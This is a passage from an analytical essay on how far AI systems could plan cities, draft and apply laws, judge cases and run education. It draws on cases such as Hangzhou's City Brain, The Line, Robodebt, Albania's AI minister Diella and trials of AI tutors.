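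Planners can't easily learn from feedback on housing. By the time an estate turns out to be a bad place to grow up, a generation of children has grown up there, and people may still disagree about what a good estate would have been. A faster computer wouldn't shorten that wait. Even in traffic planning, some effects take years to appear. A wider road that clears a jam this year may eventually encourage people to move further out and drive more.

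### How many cities are possible

Suppose a city has 100 empty plots, and each can hold housing, shops, offices, a school or a park. There are 5^100 possible plans, or about 8 × 10^69. A computer that checked a billion billion plans every second would need more than 10^44 years to finish.

The problem is hard because the best use of each plot depends on how the others are used. A school is worth more near homes, and homes are worth more near a park, so the planner has to judge the plots together. If the plots didn't affect each other, the planner could consider them one at a time and make only 500 checks, even with the same number of possible plans.

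Bettencourt makes a similar argument about a whole city. He treats it as a network of links between people, such as jobs and friendships, and asks how a planner could find the best network. A city of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Evidence from real cities suggests that the number of actual links grows roughly as N^(7/6), a little faster than the population. The number of plans is the number of ways to choose that many links from all the possible pairs, which comes to roughly

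P(N) = P₀ × e^(N^(7/6) × ln N)

where P₀ is a constant. Even ten people with 15 links between them have 45 possible pairs and about 345 billion possible networks. For a million people, the formula gives a number with about 60 million digits. (Bettencourt prints a number with about 6 million, apparently because the last step leaves out part of the exponent.) The number of atoms in the universe has fewer than 100 digits.

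He concludes that detailed planning is impossible in all but the smallest towns, however much data the planner has. He doesn't see data as the obstacle. A hundred million sensors in Tokyo, each sending one byte a second, would produce about as much traffic as an ordinary gigabit connection can carry. But sensors would still miss what people can't express or prefer to hide.

His argument shows that no computer could check every plan one by one, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. A hundred books can be arranged in more than 10^157 orders, yet a child can alphabetize them. There is no such easy way to find the best city plan, but a planner only needs a good one. The planner could start with any layout of the 100 plots, swap the uses of two of them, and keep the change if the plan improves. Each round has only 4,950 pairs to try. Like Cockshott's program for balancing an economy, this method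 can get stuck on a mediocre plan, and random changes help it escape.

Bettencourt accepts that such rules of thumb can produce workable plans, though not necessarily the best ones. He also accepts that his alternative to detailed planning, letting people choose their own homes and jobs, may not produce the best result for the city. The size of the search therefore doesn't favour either approach. A real planner chooses streets and land uses rather than friendships, so its problem is much smaller. But it also has to predict how people will live with those choices, which is harder to get right.

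### Neighbourhoods designed by machine

*Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of an AI system on this smaller problem. The system represented a neighbourhood as a network of plots, road segments and junctions. One part placed each facility, another placed the roads, and a third estimated how good the finished plan would be. The system learned by trial and error, making more than a million attempts in about two days.

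The main test used two real neighbourhoods in Beijing, each about four square kilometres. The researchers kept the existing roads and homes and set how many schools, hospitals, offices, shops and other facilities to include. The system decided where to put them. A service score measured how many types of facility residents could reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, and an ecology score measured how well parks and green space covered the area. A third score, for road density and connections, applied only in an invented neighbourhood where the system also planned the roads.

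Eight professional planners worked on the same two neighbourhoods, and the system beat all of them on both service and ecology scores. In one neighbourhood, it scored 13.6 percent higher than the best human on services and 15.4 percent higher on ecology. It produced a plan in less than a second, while a person took 50 to 100 minutes.

The researchers then showed 100 trained designers ten pairs of plans without saying which plans were the machine's. The machine's plan got 76 votes in one pair and 85 in another. In the other eight it got between 43 and 63, and the researchers reported no clear preference in most cases. The system was much better at raising the scores than at producing plans that designers preferred, which suggests that the scores don't measure some of what designers look for.

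Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues is more relevant to a government deciding what to delegate. When they asked for more facilities and gave the service score more weight, the plan scored 0.71 for service and 0.60 for ecology. When they asked for more parks and gave service less weight, it scored 0.43 for service and 0.89 for ecology. These differences are far larger than the system's lead over the best human planner, so whoever sets the weights and the number of parks influences the neighbourhood more than whoever draws the plan. *Spatial Information and the Legibility of Urban Form* (2019) recommends using urban data to inform public debate instead of treating livability as an optimisation problem. Publishing plans made with several sets of weights would follow this recommendation, and a legislature could ask a national planner to do the same.

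The experiment also left out most of what makes planning contentious. Zheng and colleagues ignored hundreds of planning rules in most of their tests, along with land ownership, rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They think their method could handle such rules, but they doubt that a few fixed measures could capture the effects of a plan for a whole city. The measures would also be subject to Goodhart's law, because a clinic counts as reachable whether or not it has a doctor.

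Newer planning systems use language models. In *CityPlanner* (2026), a language model allocates land and places roads and stations by reading files, running scripts and revising its plan after a program scores it. This process is slower than simpler methods and doesn't guarantee the best plan. The map data contains no land-ownership records or information about residents. This protects residents' privacy but prevents the model from identifying whose home or business a new road would replace. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) combines a language model with trial-and-error learning, the method Zheng and colleagues used.

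*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compared language models with professional judgment and found that the models failed systematically, especially at the practical wisdom planners use in particular situations. It recommends delegating some planning tasks and leaving others to people. Better models may remove some of those failures, so a city would have to keep testing which tasks to delegate. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes research in which language models play residents in planning discussions. These simulated residents can agree too readily, which could hide real opposition.

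### Hangzhou's City Brain

In 2016 the Chinese city of Hangzhou began work on City Brain, a system from the technology company Alibaba that adjusts traffic lights using video from junction cameras and the locations of cars and buses. It acts without waiting for approval, which is the middle grade of authority, but it makes only a narrow set of decisions.

Alibaba claims impressive results for it. CNN (2019) reported that Hangzhou had fallen from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities and that fire engines and ambulances were reaching emergencies in half the time. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that average speeds rose by 15.3 percent on roads where the system controlled 128 junctions. But CNN didn't say who compiled the ranking, and SHINE's *City makes congestion list* reports that the mapping company AutoNavi placed Hangzhou eighth in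 2016. A city can also move down such a list because traffic elsewhere has worsened.

Quartz found that the time Hangzhou's drivers spent in rush-hour traffic fell by 12.5 percent from 2016 to 2017, while the population grew by 3 percent. The data came from AutoNavi, which Alibaba owns. AutoNavi attributed some of the reduction in traffic in Chinese cities to licence-plate limits and bicycle sharing. Congestion in Shenzhen fell by 9 percent in the same year, and the most congested cities generally improved most. Some of that improvement may be chance, since a city that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next.

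Hangzhou was also extending its metro at the time, which may have helped speed up traffic. *Subways and Road Congestion*, by Gu, Jiang and colleagues, studied 45 subway openings in China and found that rush-hour speeds on nearby roads rose by about 4 percent in the first year. An effect of that size could explain part of Hangzhou's improvement, but not all of it.

Evidence from other cities makes it plausible that the traffic lights helped. *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adaptive signals cut trip times in China's 100 most congested cities by 11 percent at peak hours and 8 percent at other times. Some of the city-wide benefits are based on simulations, according to *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (Critchley, 2025). Shanghai's police say a newer AI model raised average speeds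 by 12.9 percent at 360 junctions, according to *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026). A city could test such a claim by switching the system on and off in alternate weeks and measuring trips across the whole city, including on roads the system doesn't control, because clearing one junction can move the queue to the next.

City Brain now does much more than direct traffic. For *Urban management in authoritarian China*, Lin and Wang studied official documents and interviewed ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022. They argue that the Communist Party adopted the technology largely to strengthen law enforcement, and that better information is unlikely to change officials' behaviour much. Officials know that their superiors judge them mainly on keeping order, so they will put that first whatever the data show. The sample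 is small, and many interviewees were reluctant to discuss social control. Still, the argument identifies a problem that a more capable City Brain would not solve, because officials' superiors set the priorities.

### Brasília as Scott and Jacobs would read it

Brazil built its capital, Brasília, on nearly empty land in under four years and opened it in 1960. The architect Lúcio Costa planned the city around two main axes, with separate sectors for government, banks, hotels and housing, and few ordinary street corners.

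The political scientist James Scott used Brasília as a main example in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. He called the ideology behind the city's design "high modernism", a strong confidence that experts can use science to redesign society from first principles. He argued that high modernism ignores what residents know from experience, often tacitly, and becomes disastrous when a state has the power to impose such a design and the public is too weak to resist. The planners expected the labourers who built Brasília to leave, but the labourers stayed, founded settlements and fought for the right to remain. By 1980 about three quarters of the population lived in settlements outside the original plan, while the planned part had fewer than half the people its designers expected.

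In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), the American writer Jane Jacobs argued that lively districts need a mixture of uses, short blocks, buildings of different ages, and enough people. Brasília was built with separate sectors, long blocks and only new buildings, so it failed three of these conditions. In 2016 Marco De Nadai and colleagues used mobile phone data from six Italian cities and found more activity in districts that met Jacobs's conditions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that planners could use her conditions as targets. A superintelligent AI could design a new city with mixed uses and short blocks from the start, but the city would still need time to acquire old buildings.

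Poor information explains some of Brasília's problems. The designers faced many local shops towards the housing blocks, but shopkeepers turned them round to face the road, where the customers were. A planner who knew more about shoppers might have foreseen that. Costa left out street corners on purpose, so a more capable planner with the same aim would have left them out too. The labourers' exclusion came from the government's objective and its authority. The government knew they were there but planned a capital without them, and they had little say until they occupied land.

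Scott's account is somewhat one-sided. The government did move inland to Brasília, and the city's planned centre is now prosperous and popular with many residents. UNESCO made Brasília a World Heritage Site in 1987, which protects Costa's design but makes its mistakes harder to correct.

### The Line

Saudi Arabia announced The Line in 2021 as part of NEOM, a huge development on the Red Sea. *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes a plan for two mirrored walls of buildings 170 km long and 500 metres high, with a total width of 200 metres and room for nine million people.

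The shape puts people far apart, which anyone on the project could have worked out with a simple calculation. If people live evenly along a line, the average distance between two of them is a third of its length, or about 57 km here. A circle with the same ground area would have a radius of 3.3 km, and the average distance would be about 3 km. Rafael Prieto-Curiel and Dániel Kondor made this argument in 2023.

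In a Financial Times investigation summarised by Middle East Eye's *The Line*, a planner said that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman insisted on the height of 500 metres, although advisers thought 100 metres was more feasible. The planner also said that people at design reviews were afraid and repeated whatever the prince said. According to Gizmodo, an architect warned a manager that a 30-storey building designed to hang upside down from a bridge could swing like a pendulum and break off. An internal audit put the cost of finishing NEOM by 2080 at $8.8 trillion, more than 25 times the annual Saudi budget. The audit also found "evidence of deliberate manipulation" of finances by some managers, according to The Circuit's *Neom’s woes accumulate with report detailing cost overruns*. NEOM said that the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the audit, misinterpreted the audit's figures.

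The project suffered from bad information, much of it caused by how the prince used his authority, because people who feared him had reason to hide costs and doubts. A better forecasting system would have helped only if someone had been willing to show him the forecast and he had been willing to act on it. If a superintelligent planner had the same power over people's careers, its staff would have similar reasons to flatter it, though it might be better at noticing the flattery.

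The objective was also flawed, because the prince had fixed the dimensions before anyone knew whether they served future residents. The people already living there were harmed first, and more intelligent planning would not have given them a right to refuse. Middle East Eye reports that builders demolished at least two villages, that the authorities arrested nearly 50 members of the Huwaitat tribe for resisting eviction, and that courts later sentenced five of them to death.

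By 2023 the plan had shrunk from 20 sections to three. In April 2026 the head of the fund that owns NEOM confirmed that The Line was no longer a priority, but denied that the fund had cancelled any projects. In October the government indefinitely shelved a World Cup stadium planned inside The Line, according to two sources cited in Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026). NEOM now promises on its website to build in phases in response to demand, Hochwarth reports.

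*From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026), an opinion article in Arab News, praises this willingness to change course. Changing course was better than finishing the plan, but it came after at least $50 billion in spending, while the government faced a growing deficit and a war. A lack of money forced the change after advisers and residents had been unable to. A planner that controlled a whole economy might not run short of money until it had done much more damage.

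### Planned cities that worked

In 1811 three commissioners published a plan for the streets of most of Manhattan, which was still largely farmland. They knew nothing about elevators, subways or cars. They also left too little space for parks, and in the 1850s the city had to buy land for Central Park. But they decided only where the streets went and let owners choose what to build, so owners could replace a house with a shop or an office tower, one plot at a time, as they learned what people wanted. Bettencourt similarly thinks that a city needs some general rules and shared infrastructure, because people can't do everything by organising themselves, but that residents should work out most of the details.

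Singapore shows that a government can plan much more than streets and still do well. Nearly 80 percent of its residents live in flats built by its Housing and Development Board. To build them, the government bought land compulsorily and moved villagers into tower blocks, so strong authority doesn't always lead to another Brasília. Bettencourt attributes the success of public housing in Singapore and Hong Kong to adaptable flats, homes carefully matched to what households could afford, and quick repairs.

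The board also learned from a serious mistake. Families could join its waiting list at little cost, so the list overstated demand. Many dropped out during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, leaving the board with tens of thousands of unsold flats. It then switched to building most projects only after buyers had reserved a large share of the flats, which was a better measure of demand than the list. A superintelligent planner could easily use the same rule.

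Voters also corrected the planners. In 2011, after a sharp rise in flat prices, Singapore's governing party won its lowest share of the vote since independence. The prime minister replaced the minister responsible for housing, and the housing board built many more flats.

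## Drafting and applying laws

If a farmer refuses to sell the field where the planner wants to build a hospital, the planner needs a law that lets it take the land and pay for it. Somebody has to draft that law and forecast its effects, such as how many other owners will lose land. Somebody also has to decide whether "fair compensation" includes an orchard that took thirty years to grow, and enforce the decision if the farmer won't leave. By late 2026 governments were using AI for all four tasks, mostly at the lowest grade of authority, where a person approves the result, though some had announced plans that went much further.

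### Drafting and forecasting

AI wrote its first complete law in Brazil in 2023, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. The short ordinance stopped Porto Alegre from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. A councillor had ChatGPT write it from a 49-word prompt, and he told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously. Nobody opposed the idea, so this was an easy test, but it shows that legislators can pass a law without noticing that AI wrote it.

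Most documented use is more routine. France's tax administration built a language model that summarises the thousands of amendments members of parliament propose to a budget. Officials use it to prepare the government's replies, though people sometimes describe it as parliament's tool. In American state legislatures, a fifth of staff reported using AI by the end of 2024. Schneier and Sanders would rather see legislators turn their principles into legal text with an AI tool they control than with a lobbyist's help. The comparison is fair because elected members have seldom written their own bills.

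American agencies have gone further. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on an AI tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team. It was meant to help scrap half of about 200,000 federal regulations by finding those that the law no longer required. The housing department used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules, and an employee there said it had misread the law in several places. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write new rules with Google's Gemini and had already used it to draft an unpublished aviation rule. According to notes of a meeting, the department's top lawyer told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough". An American agency must normally still publish a proposed rule, take public comments and defend the result in court, so several people can catch a bad draft before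 it binds anyone.

The United Arab Emirates made the most ambitious announcement. In April 2025 the ruler of Dubai said that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to "regularly suggest updates" to the country's laws and to issue legislation up to 70 percent faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. The cabinet's legal website, UAE Legislation, describes the project as a system for drafting, developing and implementing regulations. A later white paper promises human oversight and prioritizes clear, coherent law over "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In June 2026 the government merged its AI office and two other bodies into a federal authority that reports to the cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

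These are all plans and new offices. The 70 percent figure is a target, and the public evidence doesn't yet show what the system has drafted or how well those laws work. Most of the time spent on a controversial law also usually goes to resolving disagreement rather than drafting. The Emirates have less disagreement to resolve, since their rulers make federal law and the half-elected national council only advises.

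Forecasting a law's effects has changed least. Finance ministries have long used ordinary programs that apply a proposed tax to a sample of households and calculate who gains and who loses. These programs are fairly reliable for the tax's immediate effects but much less so once people adapt, a problem Lucas identified in economic models. The Emirati white paper relies instead on feedback after a law takes effect, which would help officials decide whether to issue guidance or adjust the text. This should work for parking fines, where the results appear within weeks. It would work poorly for inheritance law because the results, like those of housing policy, take much longer to appear.

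### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a seat in his cabinet to an AI system called Diella. It was to oversee all public procurement, or what the state buys from private companies, and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Very little legal authority passed to Diella, since the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for the system.

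Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that it was still a chatbot in February 2026 and that an IT expert knew of no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. Charter97 (2026) cites a more favourable analysis from December 2025, in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial.

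The government's own later account makes that credit hard to accept. Rama presented a new procurement model on 17 November 2026, as Kalemi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. In his speech, printed in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to begin building the electronic system. Diella would collect each company's documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. He described Diella as still being prepared for this work, and stressed that humans would still make the decisions. So 14 months after its appointment, Diella had apparently not begun the job. Rama also said that direct awards without competition had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent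 in the past year. Diella was a minister for only the last few months of that period, so something else must account for most of the drop.

Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. Even if the accusations are not proven, they point to a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister. A corrupt official can rig a tender without interfering with the AI by writing a specification that only one company can meet. An AI that scores the bids correctly will then pick that company.

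Rama has since promised 83 more AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, the assistants are expected at the end of 2026 and would record sessions, brief members on debates they missed and suggest replies to opponents.

### How AI judges compare with human ones

Many judges already ask AI for advice. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges use it in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked a model whether putting in a sunken trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Other judges are warier. In a case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments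 on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), an appeals court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The trial judge whose ruling it was reviewing had told a newspaper that AI helped him with an election case, possibly the same one. Private arbitration is moving faster, and the American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing its drafts.

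In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested what happens when a model decides the case itself. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A general had been convicted of helping another army commit war crimes, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that required this proof, which meant overturning the conviction, and others received one that did not. The description of the general also varied, although this made no legal difference. He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

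The human judges gave the precedent little weight and ruled more often for the sympathetic general. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the general's character, even when told to behave more like a human judge. Law students who had taken the same test also gave more weight to precedent and less to sympathy than the judges did. The journal version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found that other leading models mostly behaved like GPT-4o.

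A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so in *Silicon Formalism* Posner and Saran (2026) then repeated with GPT-5 an experiment about a car accident. A woman is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap. If the accident happened in Kansas but both friends live in Nebraska, a court in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened, so she gets $250,000. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the friends' home state, so she gets the full amount. The experiment also varied which friend was more likeable, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

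GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The 61 federal judges who had taken the test chose it 52 percent of the time, which is about chance. This time, sympathy had no visible effect on the judges either.

Some of the 48 percent may not be mistakes. The "most significant relationship" standard leaves room for discretion, and some judges may have used that discretion in a way the experimenters counted as wrong. The judges also had only 50 minutes, and nobody's money was at stake. More importantly, every participant received facts that were already established. Much of a real trial judge's work is deciding which witness to believe, and these experiments don't test that. They also include few close cases. Posner and Saran cite a study in which some older models changed their answers when asked about the same legal dispute again, on up to half of the questions.

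Lawyers call the models' style formalism, which means applying the rules whatever the result. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness and policy, and that the law needs them to. Posner notes that law students are formalists too, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Which style a society should want depends on what it fears. A farmer who suspects the court of favouring the government's friends should prefer a formalist judge. But people who bent the rules have also softened bad laws. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued expensive goods at 39 shillings to avoid it. A perfectly formalist court would have kept passing death sentences until Parliament changed the law.

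Developers could try to train a model to show mercy, but this would be hard. Judges' published opinions nearly always present the result as what the law required, so a model trained on them would learn what Posner calls the official story rather than the judge's actual reasons. Someone would also have to choose an objective by deciding when the planner's courts may depart from the text of the law.

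### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Automated enforcement can be stricter than any judge, and it keeps applying a bad rule until people stop it. Australia's welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, but the tax office usually had only annual totals. From 2015, a government scheme known as Robodebt divided the annual total by 26 and compared the result with the income people had reported.

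Suppose a woman earns nothing for half the year and claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Robodebt spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the months when she had no work. It therefore flags her as having hidden earnings and owing money. She then has to prove that she doesn't owe it, sometimes with payslips several years old. Officials had looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year under the earlier system, while Robodebt at its height sent out that many letters in a week.

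A federal judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, added A$112 million in a settlement, and agreed in 2025 to a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It used no advanced AI, and its computers correctly divided annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. A superintelligence would have spotted the flaw in this method, but some of the government's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and officials went ahead anyway.

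For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit over small errors in parents' claims, such as a missing signature or a contribution they hadn't fully paid. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. When parents appealed, the country's highest administrative court contributed to the harm by upholding this all-or-nothing reading of the law, until it decided in October 2019 that the law had allowed smaller repayments all along. The judges had been formalists in the same way as GPT-5. The head of the court's judicial division later apologised.

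The tax authority also used a risk-scoring program, trained on earlier cases, to choose which claims officials should examine. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

### When a test is right 95 percent of the time

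A risk score can cause harm on this scale even if it is accurate and unbiased. Suppose a million people claim a benefit and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are committing fraud. A test is right 95 percent of the time, for fraudsters and honest people alike. It flags 9,500 of the fraudsters, along with 5 percent of the 990,000 honest claimants, which is 49,500 people. Only about one in six of the 59,000 people flagged is committing fraud.

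| The test is right | Fraudsters flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of the time | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16 percent |
| 99 percent of the time | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50 percent |
| 99.9 percent of the time | 9,990 | 990 | 91 percent |

A better planner would help a great deal, since the last row has 48,510 fewer wrongly accused people than the first. What happens after a claim is flagged matters as much. If an official looks into each case before acting, honest claimants may never know they were flagged, but if payments stop automatically, the 49,500 in the first row lose their income.

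A second test, also right 95 percent of the time, would cut the list to 9,025 fraudsters and 2,475 honest people, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two programs that read the same wrong tax record will make the same mistake. An agency may also have little reason to look for its errors, because false accusations improve its figures if it reports the money it has demanded as money saved.

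Something similar could happen in American health care. In January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments. The companies receive a share of the money that refusals save. A human clinician has to review each refusal, which is a safeguard if the clinician has time to disagree. As Schneier and Sanders point out, Medicare could have used the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster.

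### Vehicles in the park

Even with fewer errors, there would still be cases where nobody can say what the correct answer is. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car or, in an example from the American legal scholar Lon Fuller, a working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. General words clearly apply in some cases but don't settle others, which Hart called the "open texture" of law.

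In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why rules leave some cases unsettled. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they therefore haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When a rule bans vehicles from a park, nobody has to choose between quiet and a child's fun until a child brings a toy car. A superintelligence would foresee far more cases and could put thousands of them to a legislature in advance. It could not resolve them from the word "vehicle", which doesn't settle whether a toy car is banned.

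Current models are good at the narrower task of predicting what people think a word covers. When the legal scholars Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT whether things like bicycles and skateboards were vehicles, its answers matched people's reasonably well. Some judges hope that such evidence will make their rulings more objective, but Pruss and Allen argue against this in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Knowing that most people would call a toy car a vehicle doesn't show that a park's ban on vehicles should cover it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that producing the words of a ruling is the easy part, and that supporters of AI interpretation can't yet explain what else would make the ruling legitimate. An article in Lawfare makes a similar case against the idea that a machine could read the American constitution without bias. Judges disagree about whether to follow what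 the constitution's words meant to the people who adopted them or to let the meaning develop. A model can apply either method, so someone has to choose one for it.

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie are more hopeful in their 2023 book *The Legal Singularity*. They expect computing to replace vague standards with detailed rules and to settle legal uncertainty on demand. The veterans could then ask about their truck before they paid for the pedestal, and get a binding answer in seconds. Tax offices already give advance rulings of this kind to companies that can afford the lawyers, and extending them to everyone would be an improvement. But each new answer would make a little law, and a planner that gave millions of answers a day would be making most of the law.

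### Reasons, stable rules and appeals

People need more from a legal system than correct decisions. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller described a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Among other mistakes, Rex keeps his rules secret, applies new ones to past actions, and changes them so often that nobody can plan. A well-meaning AI planner could easily make the last of these mistakes. If it recalculated the rules on compensation every night, each version might be slightly better than the last, but few farmers would plant an orchard that takes thirty years to grow. The planner could promise to change such rules only on fixed dates, but it would then have to enforce some laws that it already knew how to improve.

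The farmer should also get reasons he can check and dispute. Posner's first doubt about AI judges is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Human judges have the same problem, but AI has an advantage here because anyone with access to the model can rerun the case with one fact changed, which no court would allow with a human judge. If the farmer's compensation falls when only his surname changes, the stated reasons are false. He could also ask an AI judge to explain the ruling in plain language and keep asking until he understood it.

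Cost is the other strong argument for AI judges. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) recommends automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. Many Australians paid debts that they didn't owe because contesting them took more time and confidence than they had. A planner could hear every appeal within minutes and free of charge, and for someone who has just lost a week's rent, that may be worth more than a wiser judge in two years' time. (Whether people would owe obedience to such a court is a question of legitimacy, which speed doesn't settle.)

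An appeal is useful only if the second judge can see what the first one missed. A copy of the same model would probably repeat the mistake and explain it just as clearly. The appeal would have to go to people or to a system with different training, and whoever hears it would need the power to stop a practice as well as correct a single case. The Australian tribunal that heard appeals over welfare debts lacked that power. From 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged his rulings nor applied them to anyone else, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt had no way to find out about them. Averaging continued until November 2019, when the government gave up its defence in a Federal Court case over one woman's debt.

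## Running education

A planner's mistakes in education could stay hidden longer than its mistakes in law, because a child may not find out for years that a lesson was bad, while an adult who gets a wrong demand for money usually knows that something has gone wrong. The planner would also have to teach pupils, run a school system, and decide what the next generation should learn and value. Researchers have run dozens of good experiments on AI teaching, but almost none on AI running schools or choosing what schools teach.

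### AI tutors in controlled trials

Researchers usually report the effect of a tutor in standard deviations, which measure how spread out pupils' scores are. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring programmes at about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

The best-known success for AI comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 students learn one topic in class, working through problems with an instructor's help, and another with an AI tutor. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But the researchers had prepared the tutor carefully, giving it the feedback notes Kestin had planned to use in class and telling it to make students try each problem before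 it revealed the answer. Students also took the test immediately after the lesson. According to KQED, Kestin doesn't think the result means AI should replace professors.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested what happens with less preparation. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they divided nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students into three groups for maths practice. One group had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another had a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice, and the third had only its usual materials. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17 percent worse on a test taken without AI. Students with the hints solved 127 percent more practice problems but did no better on the test. A planner that judged its tutors by practice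 scores would consider both very successful, another example of Goodhart's law.

Trials in poorer countries have found larger benefits. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot as an English tutor for secondary students in Nigeria. After six weeks, these students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students outside the programme on a test of English, digital skills and AI, and 0.23 higher in English alone. The sessions took place after school with teachers present, so some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons.

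BusinessDay reported the Nigerian gain as 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) makes a similar conversion for a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. Eight weeks with Google's Gemini raised maths scores by 0.26, or 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. If both figures are right, an ordinary year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2, so the gain sounds large in years partly because pupils there normally learn so little. The strongest pupils gained most, which could widen the gap between them and their classmates.

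AI tutors can match human ones when students are willing to work. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. The AI tutors raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did. They were equivalent to human tutors overall, but the result was less clear on the verbal test. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, compared with a typical $75 for a human.

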